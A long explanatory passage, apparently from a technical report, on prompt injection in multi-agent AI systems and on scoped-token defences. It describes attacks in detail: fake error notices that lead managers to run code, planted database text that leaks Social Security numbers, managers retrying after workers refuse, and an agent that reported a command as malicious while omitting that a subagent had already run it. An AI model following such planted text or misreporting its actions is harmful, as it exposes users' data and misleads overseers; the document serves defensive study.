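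In one of PromptArmor's runs, the subagent that explored the project called a second subagent, which ran the command. The first subagent was working for the main agent, but it acted as the second's manager. The second received its task from its caller, as it would any legitimate task. A request to run a setup command would not have seemed strange, because trying out an unfamiliar project usually involves running a few, and developers normally find them in README files.

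The main agent then told the user that the project contained a malicious command and advised against running it. It did not mention that the second subagent had already run it, so the user had no reason to think that anything needed cleaning up. PromptArmor attributes the omission to context lost as the subagents reported back from one level to the next.

The script had the user's authority, much as ServiceNow's record agent had the administrator's. Cortex stores login tokens for the user's Snowflake account, and PromptArmor's script found and used these tokens to copy and then delete the victim's tables. Users could restrict the role the agent used for its own database queries, but the Cortex program and the script still had the user's full access.

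Snowflake fixed the flaw on February 28. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-6442* (2026) and notes that the attack's success depends on the model. In PromptArmor's tests, the attack worked about half the time. If an attacker plants text in a public project, five developers open it, and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent.

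## How a worker's report can redirect the manager

In the attacks on ServiceNow's agents and on Cortex Code, the agent that read the planted text could itself call in another agent. Many workers can't do this. The database worker in the recruiter's example has one tool and sends messages only to the manager. An applicant's text can still reach the email worker, because the manager reads the database worker's report before deciding what to do next.

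Suppose an applicant's free-text answer contains a notice claiming that the record is incomplete and that the company must send the full list of applicants to an outside address to complete it. The recruiter asks for a summary for Julie. The database worker reads the notice along with the other rows and mentions it in its report. The manager mistakes the notice for information about the task and tells the email worker to send the list to that address. The email worker sends it because it has received a normal request from its manager.

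| Text | Where it came from | Who seems to have written it |
|---|---|---|
| The notice in the record | the applicant | the applicant |
| The database worker's report | the applicant, reworded by the worker | the database worker |
| The manager's instruction to the email worker | the applicant, reworded twice | the manager |

This is boundary laundering, in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when one agent passes it to another. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a study of such attacks by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the agents as "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents". The database worker in this example has arguably done nothing wrong, since it found a notice in a record and reported it accurately.

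### Data and status reports

A worker's reply usually mixes what Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. The data is what the worker found, such as the applicants' names and experience. The metadata describes how the work went: whether the query ran, what error came back, which permission was missing, and what remains to do.

A manager puts the data it gets from workers into its answer, but it uses their status reports to choose its next call. If the database worker reports that the applicants table has moved, a competent manager sends it to the new table. If the worker reports that a query timed out, the manager asks for fewer rows. Developers can't simply switch this behaviour off, because a manager that ignored every error would be much harder to attack through these reports but would also fail at many ordinary tasks.

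In the ordinary design, a worker's status report and the data it has read reach the manager in one piece of free text. An attacker who controls some of the data can therefore write it to look like a status report, ideally an error message that includes a fix. The message need not contain a command. It can state that a file opens only after a certain program has run, and the manager then gives the order to run the program because getting past obstacles is part of its job. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results may not help much here, since the message contains no command and developers want the manager to follow up on errors.

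### Running an attacker's code

In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this route to run code on the user's computer. They attacked systems built with the open-source frameworks CrewAI, MetaGPT and Microsoft's AutoGen. Promptfoo's *Agent System Orchestration Hijack*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists three AutoGen arrangements among the affected systems. In Magentic-One, a manager keeps a written record of progress and makes a new plan when it judges that the work has stalled. In Selector, a model picks the next agent after each message. In Round-Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Even there, the attack worked in more than half of the runs on average.

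In these tests, an honest user made a routine request, such as to show the contents of a file or summarize a web page. The file or page contained a fake error notice with instructions to fix the problem by running the attacker's code. When the attack worked, the agent that read the notice reported a problem, and the system then had its code-running agent run the attacker's code.

The researchers ran each variant ten times, which gives only a rough success rate for any one combination of system, model and planted text. Five successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. Averages over many combinations are more precise. In the March 2025 paper, the web attack's average success rate ranges from 45 to 64 percent, depending on the system.

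The upper end of that range is probably too low. The individual results for AutoGen's three arrangements average 67, 70 and 77 percent for the web attack and 58, 64 and 58 percent for local files, so the two columns seem to be swapped in the paper's summary. Swapping them back gives averages of about 45 to 77 percent for the web attack. In the version that Triedman and colleagues presented at COLM 2025, a conference on language models, the web attack succeeded in 58 to 90 percent of trials with GPT-4o, depending on the manager. It succeeded every time against some combinations of model and manager.

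For comparison, the researchers tried older injection templates on the same systems. These templates openly tell the model to drop its task and do something else, and they almost never worked. The models and tools were the same, so the difference comes from the form of the text. Models of that period had apparently learned to disregard commands from untrusted sources but not error messages from them. Part of the gap may exist because the older templates had been public for a while and developers could have trained their models against them, as they can now train against false errors.

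In some runs, the system executed the code after a worker had refused to do so or had flagged the content as dangerous. The manager receives a refusal in the same way as any other reply, and can treat it as a warning or as a failed step. If a step fails, the manager usually rewords the instruction or tries another worker.

A manager that retries after a refusal weakens the protection that a cautious worker provides. An email worker that refuses half of the planted instructions halves the attack's success rate only if the manager accepts its refusals. Suppose the manager passes on a planted instruction in 20 percent of attempts. If it accepts refusals, the attack succeeds in 10 percent of attempts. If it instead rewords the request and asks up to two more times, with the same odds of refusal each time, the attack succeeds in 20 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5 percent.

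Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in a fourth framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, which gives agents a tool for transferring a task to another agent. In the Trail of Bits walkthrough, the web-reading worker used this tool to pass the code straight to the code-running worker, and the manager only started the job. A false report therefore has to persuade the manager in some frameworks but not in others.

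The company also built several variations:

- A web page got the worker to save a false "user preference" in its memory. The worker visited a second page later, and because of the saved preference it sent the code on that page to be run without asking the user.
- One of the worker's own tools, which had a reassuring name, added the malicious instructions to the worker's reply.
- The planted text sat in the web address itself, after the # sign. The worker had a security check that used a model to examine content from the web, but the address had come from the user, so the check never saw it.

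These are demonstrations without success rates. The first could make an incident harder to investigate, because the report that misdirects the system may come long after the page that caused it.

### A new attack or a kind of prompt injection

Researchers disagree about whether control-flow hijacking, an attack that changes which agents or tools a system calls and in what order, is a form of prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues treat it as distinct because it can succeed even if no individual agent is susceptible to direct or indirect injection. Trail of Bits considers it a variant of prompt injection that targets control flow, and Promptfoo likewise classifies it as hijacking through indirect injection.

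*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also treats all of these attacks as prompt injection, which it divides into four categories for multi-agent systems: direct injection, injection through tool outputs, injection through messages between agents, and attacks that cascade through the manager. In one cascading attack, a compromised worker's output corrupts the way the manager combines results.

Calling these attacks injection seems right, because the manager has followed an attacker's instructions, whatever the worker did. But Triedman and colleagues have a point about testing. A developer who thinks of injection as something that happens to one agent may test each worker alone, see it continue its task despite the planted text, and conclude that the system is safe, even though a worker can pass that test while relaying a false error to its manager.

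The measurements in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* support testing the connections between agents too. Injection from one agent to another succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a direct message that redefined the manager's task partway through. Filters at the edge of the system did not help against agent-to-agent injection because they inspect only what comes in from outside.

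### A leak that waits for the right user

In OMNI-LEAK (February 2026), Naik and colleagues built a system almost identical to the running example, with a manager, a database worker and an email worker. The database held employee records in two tables. Anyone using the system could query the public table, but only privileged users could access the private one, which contained Social Security numbers, the identifiers Americans use for tax and credit. The attacker wanted those numbers and had no privileges.

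The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker plants text in the public table, in a field meant for the name of a department.
2. A privileged user asks the manager an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database worker reads the planted text while looking up the answer.
3. The database worker follows the text and retrieves the Social Security numbers from the private table.
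4. It puts the numbers in its report and tells the manager to send them to the attacker's address.
5. The manager instructs the email worker, which sends them.

In many of the attacks, the planted text tells the database worker to give its user an instruction. The worker's user is the manager, so the attacker can address the manager without knowing it exists. Unlike the false error notices, this text must also deceive the worker, because the worker has to run the extra query. The attack therefore succeeds only if two models fail in succession and the third complies.

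Database access control worked as designed but did not prevent this attack. When a user without privileges is logged in, the database worker cannot read the private table or even find out that it exists, so the attacker could not have obtained the numbers by typing instructions into the chat window, however they were worded. Instead, the attacker plants text in the public table, where it stays until a user with privileges asks a question. The database then checks that user's rights and allows the query. As in AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow, the attacker relies on an honest user's privileges. After the query, the numbers are text in the manager's context window, where the database's rules no longer apply.

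Naik and colleagues leave open how the attacker would get text into the public table, but they suggest it could come from a junior employee with permission to add rows or from a customer whose complaint the company's software files automatically.

The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one where the attacker knew the names of the tables and columns and one where the attacker didn't. They tested each version with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers arrived at the correct address. Numbers sent to a mistyped address counted as a failed attack, so the results somewhat understate how often private data escaped.

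The table gives the average number of questions for each leak, as a range over the three database sizes. All the agents in a system ran on the same model.

| Model | Attacker knew the database layout | Attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 at one size, no leaks at the others | no leaks |
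| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the database's layout adds little protection. This holds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1 took about two to three times as many questions when the attacker had to guess it. The size of the database made no consistent difference, but the largest had only 100 rows in each table, so the researchers are guessing when they suggest that this carries over to production databases.

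Some of the attacks were false status reports of the kind described above, claiming that a step was blocking the request. Others appealed to policy or an audit, and others demanded a fixed reply format that included the harmful step. One attack combined all three approaches. With GPT-4.1 mini, appeals to policy needed three to five questions for each leak, compared with eight to 22 for fixed formats. The only leak from o4-mini came from a claim that something was blocking the request.

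Failed attacks often led to wrong answers. GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 100 percent of the harmless questions correctly without planted text but 62 to 78 percent with it, although only a few percent of runs ended in a leak. For every leak, several users would have received a wrong or garbled answer about Mark's department. A company that investigated complaints about these answers might find the planted text before it did serious harm, if the complaints reached someone who knew what to look for.

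### What one leak in 500 means

Naik and colleagues work out why a leak rate of one in 500 questions shouldn't be reassuring. A company of 100 people who each ask one question a day reaches 500 questions in five days, so it can expect a leak about every five days. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in the first five days is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After ten days it is about 86 percent.

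The calculation assumes that every question brings the planted row into the database worker's context window and comes from someone with access to the private table. In a real company, many questions would meet neither condition. If one in ten meets both, the average wait is 50 days. But with GPT-4.1 mini and an attacker who doesn't know the layout, a leak takes only seven to nine questions that meet both conditions, so even ten such questions a day would produce a leak within a day.

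A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero either. Each entry in the table is based on 500 runs for each database size. If none of 500 independent runs produces a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent, which is three times the rate in the five-day example. Pooling all 3,000 runs for Claude Sonnet 4 lowers that upper limit to about 0.1 percent, but only for attacks like the ten the researchers wrote, and a different attack might work.

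### A strong manager with weak workers

A company that puts its most resistant model in charge and saves money on the workers may gain little protection. Naik and colleagues tested a system with Claude Sonnet 4 as the manager and GPT-4.1 mini as both workers. It leaked once every six to 16 questions, not much better than once every four to nine when GPT-4.1 mini filled every position. When they reversed the arrangement, so that GPT-4.1 mini directed two Claude workers, four of the six settings produced no leaks, and the other two needed 84 and 250 questions.

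The researchers attribute this to paraphrasing. When GPT-4.1 mini read the planted text, it reworded the instruction in its report in a way that hid the intent. Claude Sonnet 4 often recognized injections as suspicious when it read them directly, but as manager it received only the reworded version. The experiment changed both workers at once, so a more obedient email worker may explain some of the difference. Still, the email worker receives only an instruction from its manager, while the database worker receives the attack itself. A developer who can afford only one resistant model would probably do better to use it where outsiders' text enters the system.

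In another comparison, they isolated the effect of adding a manager. They removed the email worker and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table, which the database worker can do alone. They then ran the attacks on a database worker that answered users directly and on the same worker under a manager running the same model.

| Model | Questions per leak, worker alone | Questions per leak, with a manager |
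|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 |
| o4-mini | 250 at two sizes, no leaks at the third | 225 to 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | 78 to 500 |

For three of the five models, the manager made the system clearly easier to attack. One possible reason is that the manager returns the planted request to the database worker as an instruction, which the worker is more likely to follow than text in a table row. But that doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less vulnerable. Naik and colleagues conclude only that a model's safety as a single agent doesn't reliably indicate its safety in a team, or vice versa.

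Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to make it email the numbers out, but it sometimes copied them into a database table that anyone could read. The researchers hypothesize that its training had taught it to recognize phishing, which would have made it wary of a suspicious email address but not of a database table.

### How well the models of late 2026 resist

Developers have since replaced all of these models. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the five models in OMNI-LEAK came out in 2025. Newer models resist planted text much better, though how much better depends heavily on the test.

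Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

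Rewording a message up to 200 times helps an attacker a lot, but the success rate still stayed below 80 percent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the probability of at least one success would reach about 99 percent after 25 attempts (1 − 0.822²⁵). Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others, and a few may have been impossible.

By July, Claude Opus 5 did far better. The Decoder reports that attacks on it as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

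*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, from October, resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections, which a user types, and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which the model reads in the course of its work. An injection in a worker's report is indirect. The figure for indirect injections is second-hand, from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If it is right, 2.87 percent of indirect injections succeeded, compared with 0.01 percent of direct ones.

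Cross also reports that OpenAI's own attack team, working with simulated tools, found planted texts that made agents both pursue the attacker's goal and copy the text into whatever they wrote next, including email replies, files and Slack posts. In a team of agents, a worker may leave out an ordinary injection when it summarizes what it has read, but an injection that gets the worker to copy it can reach the manager intact.

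PromptArmor, which sells security products, published the broadest comparison across developers, *FrontierBreach*, in November 2026. The study gives agents realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It adds planted text modelled on attacks the company has found in real products, and measures how often the agent does serious damage, such as sending data out or installing ransomware. Each rate has a margin of error of two to seven percentage points.

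| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

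PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and it looked for attacks that work on the best of them, but its ranking is still informative. The rate of successful attacks on OpenAI's models fell from 33.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A newer model isn't always safer, however. More attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against Kimi K3, and the difference was well beyond the margin of error. Both Kimi models have downloadable weights. Companies often choose such models because they are cheap, so they are likely to be used as workers.

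Claude Opus 5 appears in three of these tests, with rates of 0, 2.0 and 10.0 percent, so no single rate should be taken as its true susceptibility. Comparisons between years need the same caution. o4-mini leaked in one of its 3,000 OMNI-LEAK runs, a lower rate than any in PromptArmor's table. This does not show that it is more secure than Gemini 4 Carbon, because OMNI-LEAK used ten attacks that a few researchers wrote by hand, whereas PromptArmor developed its attacks to get past much stronger models.

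None of these rates separately measures the case where a manager reads another agent's paraphrase of planted text. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse in that case than would be expected from its own record. The closest recent evidence comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark of manager-led systems, where one model had a perfect record, but that record may not hold against stronger attacks.

### Hardened instructions

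A developer who can't change the model can still add explicit security rules to its standing instructions, which is called prompt hardening. For instance, a rule might say that text from tools and other agents is information and never a command. Prompt hardening takes almost no effort and can be used with any model.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a study published by Google, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) gave every agent in a multi-agent coding assistant the same security guidelines, about 500 tokens long. They then compared this version with the original in more than 150 single-message attacks and 32 that extended over a conversation.

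| Attack | Failure rate, original | Failure rate, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 19.48% | 2.60% |
| Conversation | 75.00% | 46.88% |

For single messages, the guidelines prevented about seven out of eight failures. In the longer attacks, failures fell from 24 of 32 to 15 of 32, and the attacks that still succeeded needed more turns. With only 32 conversations, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

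Once open requests stopped working, attackers succeeded by disguising what they wanted as the assistant's normal work, which Roshan and Nagesh call a functional wrapper. For example, an assistant that refuses to reveal a password might still agree to fix a program that prints its settings, including the password. The guidelines help little here because the request doesn't look like anything they prohibit.

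A false error notice exploits the same weakness, because the manager only has to try to get a stalled task moving. A general rule against obeying commands in reports would probably not cover such a notice, and a rule against acting on any error would also make the manager give up when it met an ordinary one, such as a table that had moved.

Narrower rules are more promising. The recruiter's company could instruct the manager never to email anyone whom the recruiter hasn't named. That rule would cover the applicant's notice however it was worded, and it would rarely interfere with honest work. The manager might still break it after reading a persuasive enough report, but the rule is precise enough that ordinary code could enforce it by comparing each recipient with the names in the recruiter's request.

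## Scoped tokens: limiting what each delegated task may do

A persuasive report can get a manager agent to break a rule in its instructions. Databases and mail servers run ordinary code that checks the credential sent with each request, so the report has no such effect on them. A company can therefore limit the damage from a misled manager by limiting what the worker agents' credentials allow.

An access token is a credential that a program receives from an authorization server, the service that handles logins and permissions. Most of these servers follow OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for any program that presents them.

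An agent's model never needs to see the token. The surrounding software can attach it after the model has written a tool call, so planted text can't get the model to reveal it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites similar advice from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. But a misled model can still write a harmful call, and the software will attach the token to that call too.

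### One credential for every worker

The easiest way to set up the running example is to give both workers the same token, with full access to the database and the company's mail account. The email worker could then read the database, and anyone who copied the token from a log could use the database and the mail account from another computer. The services' logs would not show which worker had made a request, and revoking the token would stop both workers.

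Many developers instead give each worker a standing service account, which belongs to a program and keeps the same rights for months. This keeps the workers' permissions separate, but the database worker has the same access when it looks up one employee's department as when it exports the payroll.

The common frameworks leave developers to limit what each delegated task may do. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in limits on delegated rights in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

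Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised worker with a shared token could carry out all 8,100, while one whose token covered only its subtask could carry out 1.5 on average. Both numbers follow from how the researchers built the simulation, so the ratio is weak evidence about real companies. More generally, a narrow token limits a worker to what its task requires, even as the company adds systems. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents.

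Narrow tokens also limit the manager, even if it has no credential of its own, because it can only cause actions that its workers' tokens allow.

### Cutting a token to the task

Four terms describe how a token can be limited:

- **Scope** is the set of actions and resources the token covers, such as reading one table.
- **Audience** is the service the token is meant for. A mail server should reject a token meant for the database.
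- **Expiry** is the time at which the token stops working.
- **Attenuation** is the rule that a delegated credential may carry fewer rights than its parent, never more.

A worker's token for a task should carry only the rights that the user has, the worker's role permits and the task needs. Without the first limit, a junior employee could read the payroll through the database worker. Without the second, an email worker could edit records whenever an administrator used it. Without the third, a worker would have every right it shares with the user during every task.

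Suppose Dana, a payroll officer, asks which department Mark works in. The company keeps departments in a public table and Social Security numbers in a private one.

| | Public table | Private table | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's rights (U) | read, write | read, write | send |
| Database worker's role (M) | read | read | none |
| Needs of this task (N) | read | none | none |
| Rights in the token | read | none | none |

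The database worker gets a token that lets it read the public table for five minutes. The email worker gets no token, because the answer goes back to Dana in the chat.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much limiting an agent's permissions by task adds to limiting them by department. The study used 100 office tasks at an invented company and 15 permissions, weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. An agent with every permission scored 31. Restricting it to its department's permissions cut that score by 27.9 percent, and restricting it further to the predicted needs of each task cut it by 84.4 percent in total. Some of the larger cut came from removing permissions that the tasks needed, because the software that predicted those needs made mistakes.

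### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to obtain such a token, known as RFC 8693. For Dana's question, it could work like this:

1. Dana logs in. The authorization server issues a token for her session, which names the manager as acting for her. The software that runs the agents stores it outside every context window.
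2. The manager tells the database worker to look up Mark's department. Before the worker starts, the software asks the authorization server for an exchange. It sends Dana's token as the *subject token* and a token identifying the worker as the *actor token*, and requests read access to the public table, with the database as the audience.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the worker may act for Dana. Her token can include a *may_act* field that names an agent allowed to do so.
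4. The server issues a new token that expires in 300 seconds.
5. The software attaches the new token to the worker's query. The database checks the audience, expiry and scope, then runs the query or refuses it.

The new token contains roughly the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject (*sub*) | Dana |
| Actor (*act*) | the database worker, with the manager nested inside as the previous actor |
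| Audience (*aud*) | the personnel database |
| Scope (*scope*) | read the public table |
| Expiry (*exp*) | five minutes after issue |

RFC 8693 calls this delegation, because the token names both Dana and the agent acting for her. The RFC also permits impersonation, where the token names only Dana and the database can't distinguish the worker from her.

The nested record is more useful for investigating an incident than for preventing one. Under the standard, a service must ignore previous actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the database could not base a refusal on which manager the query came through. The record also lists only the people and programs that took part in the exchange. If an applicant's planted text led to the query, the token would correctly name Dana, the manager and the worker, but not the applicant.

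The standard lets the authorization server decide whether the new token must be narrower than the old one. Combining several needs in one request can also widen a token by accident. Suppose a task has to read from one database and delete from another. If the software requests both actions for both databases, the token covers all four combinations, including two that the task doesn't need. Requesting a separate token for each database would avoid this.

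Revoking Dana's token doesn't automatically cancel the worker's, since the exchange creates no lasting link between them. A five-minute expiry limits how long the worker's token can remain valid after hers is revoked.

### Narrowing a token without the server

Macaroons and Biscuits are tokens whose holder can further restrict what they permit without contacting the server. A macaroon does this with a chain of codes made by HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text. Nobody can compute the correct code without the key.

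The issuer has a secret key k and creates a macaroon with an identifier, id. Its first code is

s₀ = HMAC(k, id).

The software that runs the agents then adds restrictions, called caveats. Let c₁ be "public table only", c₂ "read only" and c₃ the expiry time. Each code serves as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃).

The worker's software receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier codes. It can add a fourth caveat by computing HMAC(s₃, c₄). It can't remove the expiry time, because the shorter macaroon would need the code s₂, which nobody can compute from s₃. When the worker sends a query, the database recomputes the whole chain from k, compares the result with the code it received and checks the query against every caveat.

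The database therefore needs the secret key, or must send the token to a service that has the key. A Biscuit works similarly but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check one without holding a secret that could create new ones.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, compares the two approaches. Token exchange lets the company set policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but each exchange takes time. Narrowing offline suits agents that delegate often or across organizations, but if Dana withdraws the manager's access, there is no clear way to cancel the tokens already passed down the chain. South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. A token for finding Mark's department, for example, would need to allow only one query.

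*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a design that handles revocation by checking the whole chain of tokens at every use. Each agent that delegates signs a narrower token. The verifier then works back from the last token to the first, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the token was properly narrowed and that nobody has revoked that step. This restores some control, but the verifier must consult current revocation records each time.

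With either method, some software has to store the broader token. An attacker who can run code on the machine running that software may be able to take the token without misleading a model. PromptArmor's script, for instance, took a user's stored login tokens and used them directly.

### A leak during a privileged user's session

Suppose Dana's question about Mark triggers the OMNI-LEAK attack, in which text planted in the public table gets the database worker to retrieve Social Security numbers. The text fully deceives the worker's model, which writes a query for the private table. The software then attaches the worker's token to the query.

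| Rights in the token | Result of the query |
|---|---|
| Dana's rights (U) | the database returns the numbers |
| Dana's rights within the worker's role (U ∩ M) | the database returns the numbers |
| Those rights, limited to the task (U ∩ M ∩ N) | the database refuses |

A token that copies Dana's rights doesn't protect the private table, because she is allowed to read it. A token based on the worker's role doesn't either, because that role has to cover both tables for the days when payroll staff need the private one. Only the third token is limited to what this task needs, since looking up Mark's department doesn't require a Social Security number.

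The attacker could still try to steal the contents of the public table, but the email worker can't send anything for this question because it has no token. It would need one if Dana had asked the manager to email Julie the name of Mark's department. If that token allowed email to anyone, the worker could send the public table to the attacker. Limiting the token to Julie's address would prevent this, but mail services usually offer only tokens for sending email in general, so the company's own software would have to check the recipient.

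Hagverdiyev (2026) compared broad and narrow tokens in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*. Five small open models (three to eight billion parameters) worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After a model read a planted instruction, the software recorded its next tool call and submitted that same call under each type of token, which avoided the random variation of running the model again.

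Between 8.9 and 37.8 percent of the calls did harm with a broad token, depending on the model, and none did with narrow tokens. Hagverdiyev defined harm as carrying out a call outside the task's permissions, and the narrow tokens blocked exactly those calls, so the zero follows almost directly from the design. It shows that the code worked, and the figures for broad tokens show what share of calls it had to block. Current models would probably write fewer harmful calls than the models tested.

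The narrow tokens blocked no permitted calls. After a refusal, the models took a safe next step in 54 to 100 percent of cases, though the study did not check whether they finished the user's task. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, the agents completed five of the users' tasks with broad tokens and six with narrow ones. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad tokens and in none of 24 with narrow ones.

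Binding a token to one program's cryptographic key prevents a stolen copy from working elsewhere. It made no difference to these attacks, because a misled agent presents its own token from the program the token is bound to.

With a scoped token, an attacker can still do harm within the task's permissions. The planted text could still make the worker give Dana the wrong department. If Dana were preparing tax forms, her task would need Social Security numbers, and the token would have to cover the private table. The recruiter's task involves every applicant's record and a message to Julie, so an applicant who wants a glowing summary doesn't need any extra rights.

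Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested whether planted text could make systems using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro delete files. The software held a token for deleting files in one temporary folder. All 83 attempts to delete files outside that folder failed, but when the planted text named a target inside it, the system deleted files in 31 of 42 trials.

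Allowing the models longer outputs meant that fewer tool calls were cut off, which increased successful legitimate deletions from 120 to 144 out of 150 and successful attacks from 31 to 36 out of 42. The token could not block the attacks without also blocking the legitimate deletions, because both were requests to delete files in the permitted folder.

Of the 83 failed attempts, 34 used a symbolic link, an entry inside the folder that points to a location outside it. Leong's software stopped them by working out where each link led, whereas checking only the written path would have allowed all 34. A database can have a similar weakness if the private table can be reached through a view, which is a saved query with its own name. If the token check covers only names, the worker could read private data through the view.

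### Who decides the scope

When the database refuses the query for the private table, the manager receives an error, and managers tend to look for ways around errors. If the manager can request any scope, it can ask for a token that covers the private table. The authorization server would have no reason to refuse, because the request would be made on Dana's behalf, for rights she has, by a worker whose role permits them. The manager would again be a confused deputy, this time misusing its authority to request tokens.

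N therefore has to come from a source that planted text cannot influence. In Leong's experiments, agents without a token tried to delete files 123 times and never succeeded. But none of the agents tested could issue tokens, so the experiments did not measure the more dangerous case of an agent that can.

The developer can write the rules in advance. *AGENTCAP* requires an explicit rule for each type of agent that may delegate to another, with a limit on the length of the delegation chain. A developer could also specify that a department lookup gets only read access to the public table. Such rules suit a service desk that handles a few dozen kinds of request, but they are hard to write for a general assistant.

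Software can also infer the scope from the user's request. Noyan trained a small language model to predict which of the 15 permissions a task needs. Combined with the limits for each department, the model denied at least one necessary permission in 23 of 100 tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should wrongly deny permissions in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly denied permissions in 11 percent of tasks at the standard settings, but granted unnecessary ones in 42 percent, compared with 23 percent for the small model.

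The choice of text given to the predictor matters as much as the choice of model. Noyan warns that the predictor will grant too much access if an attacker has influenced the task description. In a manager-led system, the manager's instruction to the worker is the obvious text to use because it describes the exact subtask, but it may contain an attacker's words once the manager has read a worker's report. The user's original request is safer if the user typed all of it, but it is often vague. For example, "Which department does Mark work in?" is specific enough to determine a scope, while "Sort out Mark's transfer" is not.

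The software could ask the user to approve any additional permission. If 100 employees each make one request a day and 23 percent of those requests need an extra permission, they will see 23 prompts a day between them. That may be tolerable, but South warns that people who face too many prompts start approving them without thinking. A prompt that uses the manager agent's explanation of why it needs the permission could also repeat the attacker's excuse.

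Even a correct prediction is of little use if the permissions are too broad. Noyan's list had a single permission for reading databases, so an agent looking up Mark's department could also read the private table. That permission accounted for 34 percent of the remaining excess risk, and Noyan recommends splitting it by how sensitive the data is.

Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company. Such rules are harder to apply when a manager divides the work. The database worker's token allows only reading and the email worker's allows only sending, so checking one token at a time will never reveal the combination. The issuer would have to check together all the tokens granted for one user's request.

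### Standards in late 2026

South's October 2025 paper concludes that OAuth works well when one agent uses several tools within a single company. It finds larger gaps when agents pass tasks to other agents, especially across organizations, and describes revocation in such chains as "largely unsolved". It recommends that agents stop impersonating users and instead use tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

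Several proposals would standardize that record. McGuinness (2026) submitted a draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft distinguishes the registered application, the person who authorized the action and the agent carrying it out. It was an individual submission, and the April version expired on November 1, 2026. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes another IETF draft, HDP, which uses a chain of signatures to trace an agent's authority back to a person.

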